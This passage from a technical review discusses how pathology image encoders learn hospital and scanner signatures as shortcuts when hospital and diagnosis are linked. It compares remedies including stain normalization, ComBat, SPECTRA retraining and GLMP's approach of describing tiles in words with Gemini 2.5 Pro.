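| Tumor at B (10 tiles) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Normal at B (90 tiles) | 0 | −0.1 |

After the correction, most tumor tiles differ from most normal tiles by only 0.2, down from 1. If A had supplied only tumor and B only normal tissue, the correction would have made every value 0, leaving no difference between tumor and normal tiles.

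ComBat can account for known diagnoses when it estimates a hospital's effect. This helps if each hospital has cases from both classes, but a new patient's diagnosis isn't known yet. Adversarial training also has difficulty when the hospital fully determines the diagnosis, because the adapter would have to make the diagnosis predictable and the hospital unpredictable, although they are the same label. Zhang's 2025 experiment balanced diagnoses across hospitals, so its stable accuracy doesn't show what happens when the two are linked.

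In the GLMP study, Zhang and colleagues tested normalization under these conditions by training classifiers on 6,400 Camelyon tiles from two hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. In one training set, the classes were balanced at each hospital (Cramér's *V* between hospital and class = 0). In another, three quarters of Radboud's tiles were normal and three quarters of Utrecht's were tumor (*V* = 0.5). In the third, every normal tile came from Radboud and every tumor tile from Utrecht (*V* = 1). The test tiles always had the opposite pairing, with tumors from Radboud and normal tissue from Utrecht.

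Without normalization, the encoders did well after balanced training, but their AUC fell almost to zero after the most extreme training. The classifiers relied so heavily on the hospital signature that they ranked nearly every normal tile above nearly every tumor. Macenko normalization helped but didn't solve the problem, and Reinhard's method did worse. On TCGA lung slides from three sources, none of the encoders exceeded an AUC of 0.5 after the most extreme training. Normalization therefore leaves enough of the signature for classifiers to use as a shortcut, though these results don't show whether it also removes signs of disease.

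Matched scans are a better way to avoid this objection. SPECTRA compares images of the same patient's tissue, so differences in hospitals' patient mix can't be mistaken for scanner effects. Even if hospital B treats more advanced tumors, the encoder isn't trained to ignore how advanced a tumor is. Filiot and colleagues suggest that the directions related to stain and scanner mostly carry no useful biological information, since removing them improved performance overall.

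That is plausible, but matching has weaknesses too. PLISM's different stains are on neighboring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so SPECTRA may learn to ignore small but real differences. Hou and Huang also warn that their scanner directions may include some biological variation. And a retrained encoder can still keep enough of a signature for a classifier to use.

Grisi and colleagues' experiment, which strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis step by step, would directly test whether retraining helps, but neither the SPECTRA paper nor Filiot and colleagues report such a test on their retrained encoders. Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with less dominant signatures lost less accuracy, so retraining should help, but they compared different encoders rather than changing one.

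### Passing the image through words

GLMP comes closest to using an assistant to remove the hospital signature. It replaces most of the information in a tile with a written description, in the hope that the description leaves the signature out.

The method first uses Virchow2 to sort a slide's tiles into groups of similar tissue. It then gives example tiles to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, and instructs it to describe each group's cells and tissue structure but not the staining or brightness. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding. Each tile's final embedding is an average of these embeddings, weighted toward the groups the tile most resembles.

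On Camelyon, a linear classifier identified the hospital from GLMP's embeddings for 62% of tiles, compared with more than 99.9% for Virchow2 and 50% for guessing. On the TCGA lung slides, it was right for 47.5%, compared with 96.0% for Virchow2 and 33.3% for guessing. GLMP recognized tumors on Camelyon almost perfectly even when the hospital fully determined the class in training. On the lung slides, its accuracy fell as the link between hospital and class grew stronger, but it was the only model whose AUC stayed above 0.5.

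The instructions contributed to this. When Zhang and colleagues also asked for comments on staining, the hospital became much easier to predict from the embeddings. Sorting the tiles within each slide may also have helped, because all the tiles in a slide share a hospital.

GLMP depends heavily on the model that writes the descriptions. Tumor classification accuracy fell from 91% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74% with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two open-weight models also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On lung slides from hospitals included in training, some ordinary encoders were more accurate than GLMP, perhaps because a description leaves out fine detail. The datasets were small, with 56 slides for Camelyon and 30 for lung.

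In GLMP, a linear classifier makes the final decision from the embeddings, so GLMP isn't a pathology assistant. Zhang and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether tissue contained tumor, and it was right 86% of the time for groups of tiles and 70% for single tiles. They compared these answers only on accuracy, which doesn't show whether the hospital the tissue came from influenced the answers.

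None of the studies discussed here tested a remedy inside a pathology assistant. In an existing assistant, the connector between the encoder and the language model was trained on the original encoder's embeddings. If retraining the encoder changes those embeddings, the language model may not interpret the connector's output well, and developers would have to retrain the connector too. Filiot and colleagues tested only encoders trained on images alone, so their method may work differently on encoders like CONCH that were also trained on text.

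Stain normalization would be easier to try, because it changes only the image. But it could introduce errors, since recoloring changed some assistants' reports in PathGLS. A laboratory would need to compare the assistant's answers with known diagnoses, with and without normalization, before normalizing every slide.
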